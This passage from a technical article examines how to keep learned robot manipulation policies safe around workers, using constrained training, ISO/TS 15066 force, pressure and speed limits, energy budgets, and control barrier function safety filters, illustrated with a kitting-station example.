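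The training scenes mattered just as much. Training in simple rooms without the built-in hazards raised the cost of finding an object from 1.85 to 5.01 and reduced success to 64.5%. A kitting robot would presumably need similar exposure to hazards, so its training should include the disturbances from the tester's catalogue, such as a trim piece slipping right next to the slit.

In one experiment that fairly closely resembles a mishap, the robot received unfamiliar goals and instructions, so it failed at practically every task. FLaRe's policy accumulated an average cost of 71.68, largely through behaviour such as repeated collisions, compared with 2.20 for the constrained policy. The constrained policy typically explored cautiously for a while, then often stopped moving much when it found no solution. This is sensible when a robot is looking for an object in a house, but not when it is holding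 a hot pan.

Constrained training is a good choice for harms that software can detect and a simulator reproduces well. Collisions meet both conditions better than scratches do. Zhang and colleagues also ran their policy on a real robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they describe this as a demonstration and give no counts.

Later work tries to reduce the amount of harm needed for learning. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy on future safety costs predicted by a learned video model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to estimate from camera images how close the robot is to a state it cannot safely get out of. Training rewards the robot for doing the task while it is within the safe region, and teaches it to return to safety when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, this method reduced safety costs by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised task success by 13 percentage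 points.

### What a low average cost can hide

The limit in constrained training applies to an average, and an average can stay low while something terrible happens occasionally. Suppose the developer of the kitting robot assigns a cost of 1 to a scuffed tray and 1,000 to a crushed finger, and sets the limit at 0.5 per tray. Two policies might then look like this:

| | Scuffed trays | Crushed fingers | Average cost |
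|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40% of trays | None | 0.4 |
| Policy B | None | 1 in 2,500 trays | 0.4 |

Both satisfy the limit, and training has no reason to favour A over B on grounds of safety. At 1,000 trays a day, policy B crushes a finger every two and a half days. A limit $b$ on the average guarantees only that a run with a cost of $c$ or more has a probability of at most

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{b}{c}$$

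which here is 1 in 2,000.

Scoring every violation as 1 makes the problem worse, because a crushed finger then counts the same as a scuff. Policy B's average cost would be 0.0004, which looks almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues chose this scoring for clarity, and say that real deployments need costs weighted by severity.

The paper's breakdown by type of hazard shows how a total can mislead. In one comparison, the overall cost fell from 12.01 under FLaRe to 1.77, and about 97% of the improvement came from fewer collisions in corners and blind spots. Contact with dangerous equipment, such as hot stoves, rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. Both figures are low enough that the difference may be chance, and both are below the 0.218 of the policy from which the two methods started. Still, someone who saw only the total would not know that the robot touched dangerous equipment at least as often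 as under FLaRe.

A separate limit for each severe event is an improvement. A limit of zero rules the event out completely, because a penalty that is never negative can average zero only if the event never happens. In practice, training has to estimate the average from a sample. An event that occurs once in 100,000 runs will appear in only about 1% of batches of 1,000 runs. In all the other batches the measured penalty is zero, so the penalty weight does not rise and the policy learns nothing about the event. *VLSA* (2025) points out that training of this kind usually makes safety a soft objective, and that nothing enforces the boundary while the robot is running. Hard constraints enforce it at run time.

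### Making one movement likely and ruling another out

Steering towards a behaviour works if the wanted movement usually happens. Excluding a behaviour works only if the unwanted movement practically never happens, including in situations that nobody tried. In symbols, steering aims for a high value of $P(\text{wanted} \mid s)$ in typical situations $s$, whereas exclusion requires

$$P(\text{unwanted} \mid s) \le \delta \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ the robot may meet}$$

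with a very small $\delta$. The same result can be good by one standard and hopeless by the other. Cutting instruction violations from 34% to 12%, as in *FineVLA*, is real progress in steering. As a ban, it would fail one time in eight.

Prompts also work better for requesting a movement than for forbidding one. The labels in these training sets mostly describe what a robot did, so there are many examples of instructions like "set the trim down and regrasp it" but probably very few like "do not wedge the trim". The policy can also still produce the forbidden movement, particularly after light fine-tuning.

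Most of the experiments measure how well a policy does what someone wants. For each experiment, the table lists whatever comes closest to testing an exclusion.

| Method | Closest test of exclusion | Tested during recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Doing a familiar task in reverse, against habit | No |
| Steerable Policies | Correcting a reach for the wrong object | Yes, but with no forbidden recovery |
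| *FineVLA* | Share of instructions violated | No |
| *ReSteer* | Abandoning the old task after a switch | No |
| Activation steering | Moving the gripper away from a named target | No |
| *SafeVLA* | Contact with dangerous equipment | Partly, in runs where every task failed |
| *ShieldVLA* | Average cost of unsafe behaviour | It trains a return to safety, but the headline result is an average |

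*SafeVLA* offers the most relevant evidence, because it forbade any contact with dangerous equipment and counted how often contact happened. The refusal training in the HazardArena study also tested whether a behaviour can be ruled out, but only for hazardous instructions. The operator of the kitting station needs an experiment that forbids a particular way of recovering from a mishap and then causes that mishap.

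The tester could make the trim slip beside the slit repeatedly, with the steering switched on, and count the wedges. If there are none in $n$ independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. After 300 trials without a wedge, that upper limit is 1% of such slips. If the trim slips five times a day, a 1% rate still means one wedge every 20 days on average. The operator may accept this if a wedge only scratches paint. If a wedge could crush a finger, the acceptable rate is too low for any practical number of trials to confirm, so the protection has to come from outside the policy.

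Steering is still useful in that case. Suppose the unsteered policy goes for the slit in half of those five daily slips, and a separate check stops it each time. The check then stops the robot two or three times a day. If steering reduces the share to 2%, that happens about once every ten days, and the worker who answers the call is less likely to be in the habit of dismissing it.

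## Limiting force, speed and energy in contact

Steering can make a dangerous movement rare, but protecting a worker's fingers requires a limit that holds whatever the policy outputs. Industry already has a method called power and force limiting, in which engineers design and control a robot so that contact with a person stays below set force and pressure limits. The method was developed for robots with fixed programs. The calculation behind the limits is harder when a robot improvises, because it may change its load, pose and even its tool while it works.

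### Force, pressure and the type of contact

Force is the total push, in newtons. Pressure is that force divided by the contact area, here in newtons per square centimetre. The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes quasi-static contact as clamping a body part that cannot escape, such as a hand caught between a gripper and a tray. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that can recoil, such as an upper arm.

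ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, bases its limits largely on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. It also draws on earlier data. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's quasi-static force limits and the stiffness and effective mass it assigns to each part of the body. The transient limits below are double the quasi-static limits, except for the skull and face, following the rule in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

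| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Transient limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
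| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 |

The figures for the head and neck do not make it acceptable for a robot to hit them. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires a layout that generally rules out contact with the head, and that the eyes and larynx never be points of contact.

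These limits are now part of ISO 10218-2, the main international standard for industrial robot installations. The 2025 edition puts them in Annex M (ISO, 2025), and Zanella and colleagues report that they are unchanged. Annex M is "informative", meaning its numbers are guidance, although the main text has its own clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying contact limits. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not apply to a robot in somebody's kitchen.

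ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, which includes the tool, the workpieces and the task program, can qualify as collaborative. If an improvising robot picks up a screwdriver or invents a new way to recover a washer, it may no longer be running the application that the engineer assessed.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can control the force of an impact indirectly, by setting the speed at which the robot arrives. ISO/TS 15066 relates the two by modelling the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$, the body part has effective mass $m_H$ and is at rest, and the spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the soft tissue.

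The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy that has gone missing by then is in the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12\,\mu v^2, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_H} + \frac1{m_R}$$

A spring under force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

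$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Researchers disagree about whether this formula includes a safety margin. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, consider it very conservative, partly because the specification assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference, because it happens after the force has peaked. They are right within the two-mass model, so engineers can't count on that assumption for a safety margin.

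For the robot's effective mass, the specification uses half the mass $M$ of the moving parts plus the load:

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_{\text{load}}$$

Suppose the kitting robot's moving parts weigh 20 kg. With a 2 kg load, its effective mass is 12 kg. For an impact on the chest, $F$ is 280 N, $k$ is 25,000 N/m and $m_H$ is 40 kg, so $\mu$ is 9.2 kg and the speed limit is 0.58 m/s. If the robot improvises by lifting a 10 kg casting out of the way, $\mu$ rises to 13.3 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.48 m/s. A controller that still assumed the 2 kg load would let the arm hit the worker's chest with about 336 N, a fifth over the 280 N limit.

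The difference between a free hand and a trapped one is much larger:

| Contact | 2 kg load | 10 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 0.58 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.15 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside and the load hardly matters, but a trapped hand cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation for a trapped hand should therefore treat the hand's mass as infinite, so that $\mu$ equals $m_R$, and use the lower quasi-static force. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, which would allow 0.68 m/s with the 2 kg load. Zanella and colleagues warn that this approach may underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, hands and arms. A kitting robot regularly reaches into trays and bins, where it could trap a hand, so the stricter calculation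 should apply there.

The robot's effective mass is also only an approximation. It really depends on the arm's pose and on the direction $u$ of the impact:

$$\frac{1}{m_u} = u^{\mathsf T} J\, I^{-1} J^{\mathsf T} u$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, which describes the arm's geometry, and $I$ is its inertia matrix. An almost fully stretched arm, for instance, is much harder to push back along its own length than sideways. On a Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues found that the simple formula usually gives a lower speed limit than this one, which wastes time. In poses where the true mass is higher than the formula's, however, the limit is too high. An improvised recovery can put the arm in poses that nobody reviewed, so the controller should either compute the mass continuously or assume the worst pose within reach.

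The speed limit must likewise account for the load. The operator can set the speed for the heaviest object the gripper can lift, which in the chest example lowers the speed by 17% at all times. Or the controller can estimate each object's weight from the joint torques after every grasp, but then people's safety depends on that estimate.

### How a sharp tool defeats a force limit

A contact has to satisfy the pressure limit as well as the force limit. With a contact area $A$ and a pressure limit $p_{\max}$, the permitted force is

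$$F = \min(F_{\max},\; p_{\max}\,A)$$

The Mainz study put the pressure limit for the back of the hand at 190 N/cm². If the robot holds a screwdriver with a tip measuring 1 mm by 5 mm, the contact area is 0.05 cm². A controller that holds the force to 140 N, the force limit for a hand, would still allow a pressure of 2,800 N/cm², almost 15 times the pressure limit. To stay within the pressure limit, the robot could press with no more than 9.5 N.

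Even that figure is doubtful, because the Mainz probe had a flat face of 1.4 cm² and rounded edges, so the study does not show how well skin withstands a sharp point. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, note that power and force limiting does not allow sharp contacts. At the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, they swung a weighted pendulum at volunteers' arms and hands. One impact had a peak force of 928 N but a pressure of only 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. Another peaked at 292 N but reached a pressure of 366 N/cm², and the pain was rated at 4. These are single impacts from a pilot study, but they illustrate that force alone can be a misleading measure of pain.

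Zanella and colleagues point out that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed as long as pressure is the tighter limit. On the back of the hand, force becomes the tighter limit once the contact area exceeds about 0.74 cm², and padding the surface further no longer raises the permitted force. DGUV explains that force still matters when the surface is soft because a broad push can overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

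A weak robot doesn't solve the problem of sharp tools either. Part 1 of the 2025 standard creates a class of very weak robots, with at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, *New standards for industrial robots*, 2025). The hardware must be incapable of exceeding these limits, whatever the policy. But 50 N on the screwdriver's tip is still 1,000 N/cm². Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked in 2016 whether a weak robot handling a knife is acceptable.

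The parts a robot carries can also be sharp. DGUV advises designers to turn the edges away from the operator, but a robot that drops a bracket and improvises a new grip may carry it edge outwards. If the pressure limit depends on how the robot holds a part, the operator should assume the worst grip, or have the robot put the part down and start again.

### How far to trust the numbers

Later measurements suggest that some of the limits are too high. Behrens and Elkmann's preliminary results put the onset of pain from a blunt impact on the chest muscle at 130 N, less than half of the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for the chest. If the limit were 130 N, the kitting robot's speed limit with a 2 kg load would fall from 0.58 to 0.27 m/s. When Behrens and Elkmann repeated the Mainz pressure test on that muscle with ten people, they measured 60 N/cm², compared with 170 N/cm² in the Mainz study.

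Behrens and Elkmann also observed that the thresholds for pain were higher than those for injury, which they defined as bruising or swelling. Zanella and colleagues, like the specification, use pain as a cautious stand-in for injury because they expect pain to come first. If the observation holds up, it undermines this basic assumption of the method. The injury tests involved few people and only the arm and hand, so they don't settle the question.

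Another ISO committee has drafted much lower limits for machinery in general. *Safety of machinery* (2025) limits contact that may happen any number of times to 44 N for an impact and 22 N for a sustained push. For contact with the same person at most once a day, the limits rise to 120 N and 43 N. ISO sent the draft back to the committee in February 2026, so its limits are not official. Its distinction by frequency is still useful, because a robot that improvises 20 times a day near the same worker might bump that worker more than once.

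The robot limits are also under revision. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has calculated new limits for all 29 points on the body from tests on more than 100 people, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists an ISO project on contact thresholds that began in June 2025. For now, an engineer should treat the published limits as upper bounds and stay well below them wherever the task allows.

### Capping torque, speed and stiffness

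A gentle policy does not count towards meeting these limits. For the measurements, DGUV requires the engineer to switch off any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, or to assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach. The safety functions themselves need enough redundancy that a single fault does not disable them.

The usual safety functions monitor torque or force, speed and position. A torque cap limits how hard the motors can push, but the resulting force depends on the arm's pose. A joint capped at 40 newton metres can push with 50 N at 80 cm from the joint and 200 N at 20 cm. A torque cap also cannot prevent the first peak of force in an impact, which comes from the mass already in motion, so the robot needs a speed cap as well. Both caps reduce performance because they limit how much the arm can lift and how fast it can work.

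Position monitoring can recover some of that speed. If the kitting robot could reach a worker's face, its limit under the formula would be 0.13 m/s with a 2 kg load, compared with 0.58 m/s for the chest. Keeping the arm below head height, with a layout that stops people from leaning in, makes the higher limit possible in open space.

After the first impact, the impedance controller acts like a spring, pushing with a steady force equal to its stiffness multiplied by how far the target position has moved ahead of the gripper. Suppose a gripper travelling at 0.5 m/s hits an obstacle at the start of a half-second action chunk. By the end of the chunk, the target position is 25 cm beyond the obstacle. The arm then pushes with 125 N at a stiffness of 500 N/m, or 500 N at 2,000 N/m, unless a torque cap limits the force. The controller should therefore limit both its stiffness and how far the target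 position can move ahead of the gripper.

Low stiffness makes the arm less accurate. At 500 N/m, the arm sags by 2 cm under an unexpected extra kilogram in the gripper, and by 20 cm if the unexpected load is the 10 kg casting.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use impedance control differently, to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. A lower effective mass raises the permitted speed, and in their simulations of two arms the robots moved faster while meeting the limits. For the kitting robot, halving the effective mass from 12 to 6 kg would raise the chest limit from 0.58 to 0.78 m/s. The controller then has to produce this effect during the impact itself. In the two-mass model, the time until the force peaks is

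$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{k}}$$

which is 30 milliseconds for the chest and about 4 for a free hand. A controller running at 1,000 Hz gets some 30 updates in the first case and four in the second. The policy, which may not look again for half a second, gets none. A robot that relies on this method to go faster needs a controller as dependable as any other safety function.

### Energy budgets

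Since the speed limit comes from an energy limit, a controller can also enforce the energy limit directly. Benzi and colleagues do this with an energy tank, a running account in software of how much energy the controller may still put into the arm. Speeding the arm up takes energy out of the tank, and slowing it down puts energy back. If $H$ is the arm's kinetic energy and $T$ the energy in the tank, then during free motion

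$$H(t) + T(t) = H(0) + T(0)$$

Apart from a small reserve, the arm's kinetic energy can never exceed the starting total, whatever movement the policy proposes. When the energy tank runs low, the controller scales down the commanded force without changing its direction. The energy limit for each part of a person's body is $F^2/2k$, and the controller switches between limits according to which part is closest.

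The limit for a brief impact on the chest is 1.57 joules. Within that limit, an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg could reach 0.51 m/s, and one with 20 kg could reach 0.40 m/s. The controller does not need a value for the mass, because a heavier arm gains less speed from the same energy. This is an advantage when a robot may pick up something nobody planned for.

The advantage is smaller for lifting. Raising the 10 kg casting by 10 cm takes almost 10 joules, over six times the budget. Benzi and colleagues' model leaves gravity out, so the controller has to know the casting's weight and compensate for it separately. They validated their method only in simulation.

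The budget is also hard to size. Zanella and colleagues warn that a very full tank gives hardly any protection, while one with too little energy may run out before the task is finished. Because nobody can calculate in advance how much energy an improvised recovery will need, the engineer should set the budget by what a person can withstand and accept that some recoveries will stop before they are complete.

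Even a permitted amount of energy can cause a hazardous jerk if it is released suddenly. Researchers therefore also limit power, the rate at which energy flows, through extra damping or a software "valve" on the tank. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent design that can strictly limit either energy or power, but not both at once. Power may also be a better measure of harm. In Behrens and Elkmann's tests, power per unit area was the only quantity whose injury threshold did not seem to depend on the shape of the object.

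### Soft hardware and skin that senses contact

Soft material between robot and person works without any software. A pad acts as a second spring in line with the tissue, so the combined stiffness is lower:

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{total}}} = \frac{1}{k_{\text{tissue}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{pad}}}$$

A pad as stiff as the chest would halve the total stiffness and raise the kitting robot's limit from 0.58 to 0.82 m/s. But it would compress by 11 mm at 280 N, so it must be thicker than that and would take up space around the arm. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested such skins on several robots and found that including the skin's softness in the ISO/TS 15066 formula made the formula's predictions more accurate overall. In those tests, at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, the force never exceeded 280 N, even on a conventional industrial robot that did not detect the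 collision.

Designers can also build springs and dampers into the joints, which absorb part of the impact but make the arm harder to position precisely. Neither measure covers the object in the gripper, which is often the first thing to touch a worker's hand at a kitting station.

A tactile skin lets the controller tell where on the arm a contact occurs and how hard it is. This helps where cameras cannot see, for example when the robot's elbow pins someone while its gripper is in a bin. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid that has an independent safety controller and a skin that senses force, pressure, temperature and nearby objects. Generative Bionics plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. The sensors cost money and need wiring, and a skin that detects only contact cannot soften the first few milliseconds of an impact.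 Sensing a person before contact gives the robot time to slow down.

### Keeping a distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so it is at rest before they can touch. Laser scanners, cameras or pressure-sensitive mats detect the person. The required separation depends on the robot's stopping distance, and ISO made the annex on calculating it normative, meaning its contents are requirements.

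The method works for any movement the policy might produce, including one with a sharp tool. However, it takes up floor space, interrupts work, and does not allow a person and a moving robot to work side by side. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe earlier work that combines it with power and force limiting, so that the robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a contact-safe speed when somebody comes close.

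Zanella and colleagues calculated how the speed limit for a Franka arm without a tool depends on the information available to its controller. If the controller uses the arm's effective mass and can rule out trapping, the average limit is 1.55 m/s for the chest and 2.21 m/s for the hands. If it uses the simple formula for the robot's mass and must allow for any contact trapping a person's face, the limit is 0.10 m/s everywhere. Most industrial sites still use fixed, cautious limits because the sensing is immature and smaller companies prefer simple, cheap installations.

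Suppose the robot at the kitting station has to slow from 0.48 to 0.11 m/s over the last 10 cm before every bin and tray, in case a hand is there. Each approach then takes 0.7 seconds longer. With four parts per tray, and so eight approaches, the delay adds up to about an hour and a half over 1,000 trays a day. Using a scanner to trigger the slow approach only while the worker is refilling bins would save most of that time.

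### When the task needs more force than a person can bear

All these methods have difficulty when a task needs more force than is safe for a person. If a bracket takes 200 N to seat and the limit for a trapped hand is 140 N, no single force limit allows the task and protects the hand. A force sensor alone cannot show which limit should apply, because a finger and a tight slot can give the same reading.

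The best option is to reduce the force the task needs, for instance by changing the part or using an enclosed press to seat it. Otherwise the limit has to depend on what the robot is touching, and something other than the policy has to determine what that is. Position is the most practical evidence. Suppose the bracket first meets its slot 3 mm above its final position, leaving a gap too small for a fingertip. The safety controller can then limit the robot to a light force until the last 3 mm and allow 200 N only from there. If the bracket meets resistance 12 mm up, something is in the way, possibly a finger, and the light limit still applies.

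This works only while the controller has the bracket's correct position in the gripper. If the robot drops the bracket and improvises a new grip, the bracket may sit a centimetre lower or at an angle, and the measured depth will no longer correspond to the gap. After any regrasp, the higher limit should stay locked until the robot has measured the new grip with a fixed stop or a separate sensor. An improvised recovery would always run at the light limit, because nobody has worked out in advance what the robot should touch during it.

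The limits below set numbers for the light and working force classes in the station's permission table. They assume that the painted trim withstands 20 N and that the robot may be carrying up to 10 kg.

| Situation | Limit on sustained force | Speed limit | What the safety controller checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody within the monitored area | What the parts withstand | The arm's normal maximum | Scanner around the station |
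| Worker nearby, arm in open space | 20 N | 0.48 m/s | Arm below head height, speed, force |
| Gripper close to a bin, tray or fixture | 20 N | 0.11 m/s | Gripper position, speed, force |
| Last 3 mm of seating a bracket | 200 N | 0.02 m/s | Depth, and the grip since the last regrasp |
| Sharp object in the gripper | No contact with a person | Stop before anyone can reach the arm | Scanner, and a record of the object |

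The force column does not limit the first peak of an impact, which depends on speed. At a contact speed of 0.11 m/s, a trapped hand would briefly feel up to 140 N before the force settled at 20 N, and a sharp edge could still exceed the pressure limit. The engineer therefore has to round or cover edges and measure the pressure with the real parts.

A 20 N force limit means that some recoveries will fail. If a bracket jams halfway into its slot after a regrasp, 20 N may not free it, and the robot has to call someone even though a harder push would have worked. The call costs a few euros. If a finger were under the bracket, the harder push would exceed the limit for a trapped hand by more than 40%.

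These limits are for accidental contact. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards contain little on continuous contact, such as carrying a part together or guiding someone's arm, where repeated loads well below the pain limit may still strain muscles and joints. A robot that improvised a way to steady a worker's arm could stay within every limit in the table and still injure the worker over several weeks.

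## Checking each movement before it is carried out

A safety filter is a separate component that alters or blocks any movement proposed by a policy that would break a constraint. It tries to prevent collisions, whereas limits on force and speed make them less harmful. SafeVLA trains the policy itself to be more cautious, but a filter checks the policy's output without changing the policy, so improvised movements get the same check as demonstrated ones. However, recovering from a mishap often requires movements that an ordinary collision filter forbids.

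### The barrier condition

A filter needs a number for how safe the current situation is. Engineers write it as $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and define it so that $h(x) \ge 0$ in every permitted state. Together, the permitted states form the safe set. Suppose the gripper at the kitting station must stay at least 0.10 m from the worker's hand. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, then

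$$h = d - 0.10$$

It isn't enough to check that $h$ is positive, because a fast gripper can be outside the limit now and through it a moment later. The filter therefore also restricts how quickly $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a constant the engineer chooses. The closer the gripper is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it must not move any closer. If the condition holds at every moment, $h$ never drops below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which is always positive. A function $h$ for which the robot can always satisfy the condition is called a control barrier function.

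If the hand is still and the gripper approaches it at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.10)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach a hand 0.30 m away at 0.4 m/s and a hand 0.15 m away at 0.1 m/s. Now suppose the camera overestimates every distance by 5 cm:

| True distance | Permitted approach, correct distance | Permitted approach, 5 cm overestimate |
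|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | None | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.05 m | Must retreat at 0.1 m/s | None |

At 15 cm, the error doubles the permitted speed, and the gripper can come within 5 cm of the hand while the filter still calculates a gap of 10 cm. With an error of 10 cm, the gripper could touch the hand. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves more generally that, with a strengthened form of the barrier condition, the original guarantee still holds for small measurement errors. For larger errors, the robot is guaranteed only to stay within an enlarged set of states, including some the engineer meant to rule out.

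The check can allow for measurement error by subtracting the largest likely error from every measured distance. With a 5 cm allowance, the gripper would stop 15 cm from the hand whenever the measurement was correct, so it would have to wait more often while the worker refills a bin.

The formula also assumes that the hand is still. If the worker reaches towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the limit becomes

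$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.10) - 0.5$$

At 0.30 m this gives −0.1 m/s, so the gripper has to back away. A filter that ignored the hand's movement would let the gripper keep approaching at 0.4 m/s.

### Finding the nearest permitted action

The filter then has to choose a movement. The usual method is to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

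If the proposal satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Suppose the hand is 0.15 m straight ahead and the policy proposes moving forward at 0.3 m/s and left at 0.2 m/s. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.1 m/s and leaves the leftward speed alone. If the policy proposes only forward movement, the gripper slows almost to a stop in front of the hand, because the nearest permitted action includes no sideways movement to get around it.

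Each obstacle adds its own condition. If the conditions contradict one another, no action satisfies them all, and the robot needs a fallback such as stopping.

This optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. The filter in *VLSA* takes about a third of a millisecond per step, so it can check every movement in an action chunk just before the robot carries it out. Checking only once per chunk would give much weaker protection. At 0.4 m/s, the gripper would use up all 0.20 m of available room in a half-second chunk, and the filter would not react if the hand moved during that time.

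### States from which it is too late

The barrier condition protects the hand only if the arm can brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit as the gap closes. An arm moving at the limit has to decelerate at $\alpha v$, which is a gentle 0.8 m/s² in the example. With $\alpha = 10$, the value in *VLSA*, the same gap would permit a speed of 2 m/s and require braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity.

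Reachability methods take such physical limits into account. Suppose the arm can brake at no more than 2 m/s² and is approaching the hand at 1 m/s from 0.30 m away. The gap is still three times the minimum, but the arm needs 0.25 m to stop. Even if it brakes immediately, the gripper will end up 0.05 m from the hand, which is closer than the minimum allows.

To find all such states, the software works out the best the robot could still do from each one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, define the value of a state $s$ as

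$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; h(s_t)$$

For each way of acting $\pi$, the inner part finds the most dangerous moment that would follow. The outer part picks the way of acting whose most dangerous moment is least dangerous. In the braking example, $V = -0.05$. A negative value means the robot will break the constraint whatever it does, so the filter must intervene while the value is still positive.

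The software can compute $V$ by working backwards. A state is only as good as its current $h$ or the best state the robot can reach from it next, whichever is worse:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The calculation soon becomes enormous. An arm with seven joints has 14 positions and velocities, and ten values for each would make $10^{14}$ combinations before including a single object. Classical reachability therefore works for simple systems with known physics, and for camera-driven robots researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$. The approximation gives up the guarantee.

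Another approach works forwards, and only a fraction of a second ahead. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, compute everywhere the arm could be during its next short movement and the braking that would follow. They also compute everywhere the person could be in that time, given a maximum speed, sensor delay and measurement error. The robot makes the movement only if the two regions do not overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The robot always has a verified stop available, provided the person stays within the assumed speed and the sensors within the assumed error.

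### Three filters tested on robot policies

*VLSA* describes a plug-in constraint layer for existing VLAs. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector locates it in the camera images. The software encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and uses the gap between them as $h$. The researchers tested the layer on π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with obstacles near the target or across the robot's path. Collisions became much rarer and task success rose, largely because π0.5 without the layer often knocked things over and then could not reach its target. Success fell only on the longest tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%.

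This layer fixes the obstacle's position at the start. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks every object as an ellipsoid and updates the positions 20 times a second. It must also identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. The researchers found that one small part of π0.5, an attention head, consistently focuses on the object the robot is moving towards. The filter exempts that object and treats the rest as obstacles. If the signal is unclear, it treats everything as an obstacle.

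In tests with moving obstacles added to SafeLIBERO, the robot collided in 27% of runs when the filter tracked the obstacle's position, and in 71% when the filter received the exact position at the start but no updates. The filter without updates did slightly better when obstacles stayed still, so the tracking filter's advantage comes from keeping positions current.

Neither filter can enforce a rule that has no simple geometric form, such as "do not spill the liquid". Latent filters try to do so by judging safety from a neural network's internal representation of the scene instead of measured distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) demonstrates one on a real robot arm handling a bag, where the unfiltered sequence of movements always spilled the contents. Tabbara and colleagues give the filter its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A network estimates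 the reachability value of each proposed action under that rule. If the value is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the closest one that the network rates as safe.

| Filter and test | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Task success, unfiltered | Task success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in constraint layer, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
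| Attention-guided filter, still obstacles | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| Attention-guided filter, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Language-conditioned filter, moving a block | 76.0% | 46.0% | 100% | 40.0% |
| Language-conditioned filter, wiping a table | 84.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% | 6.4% |

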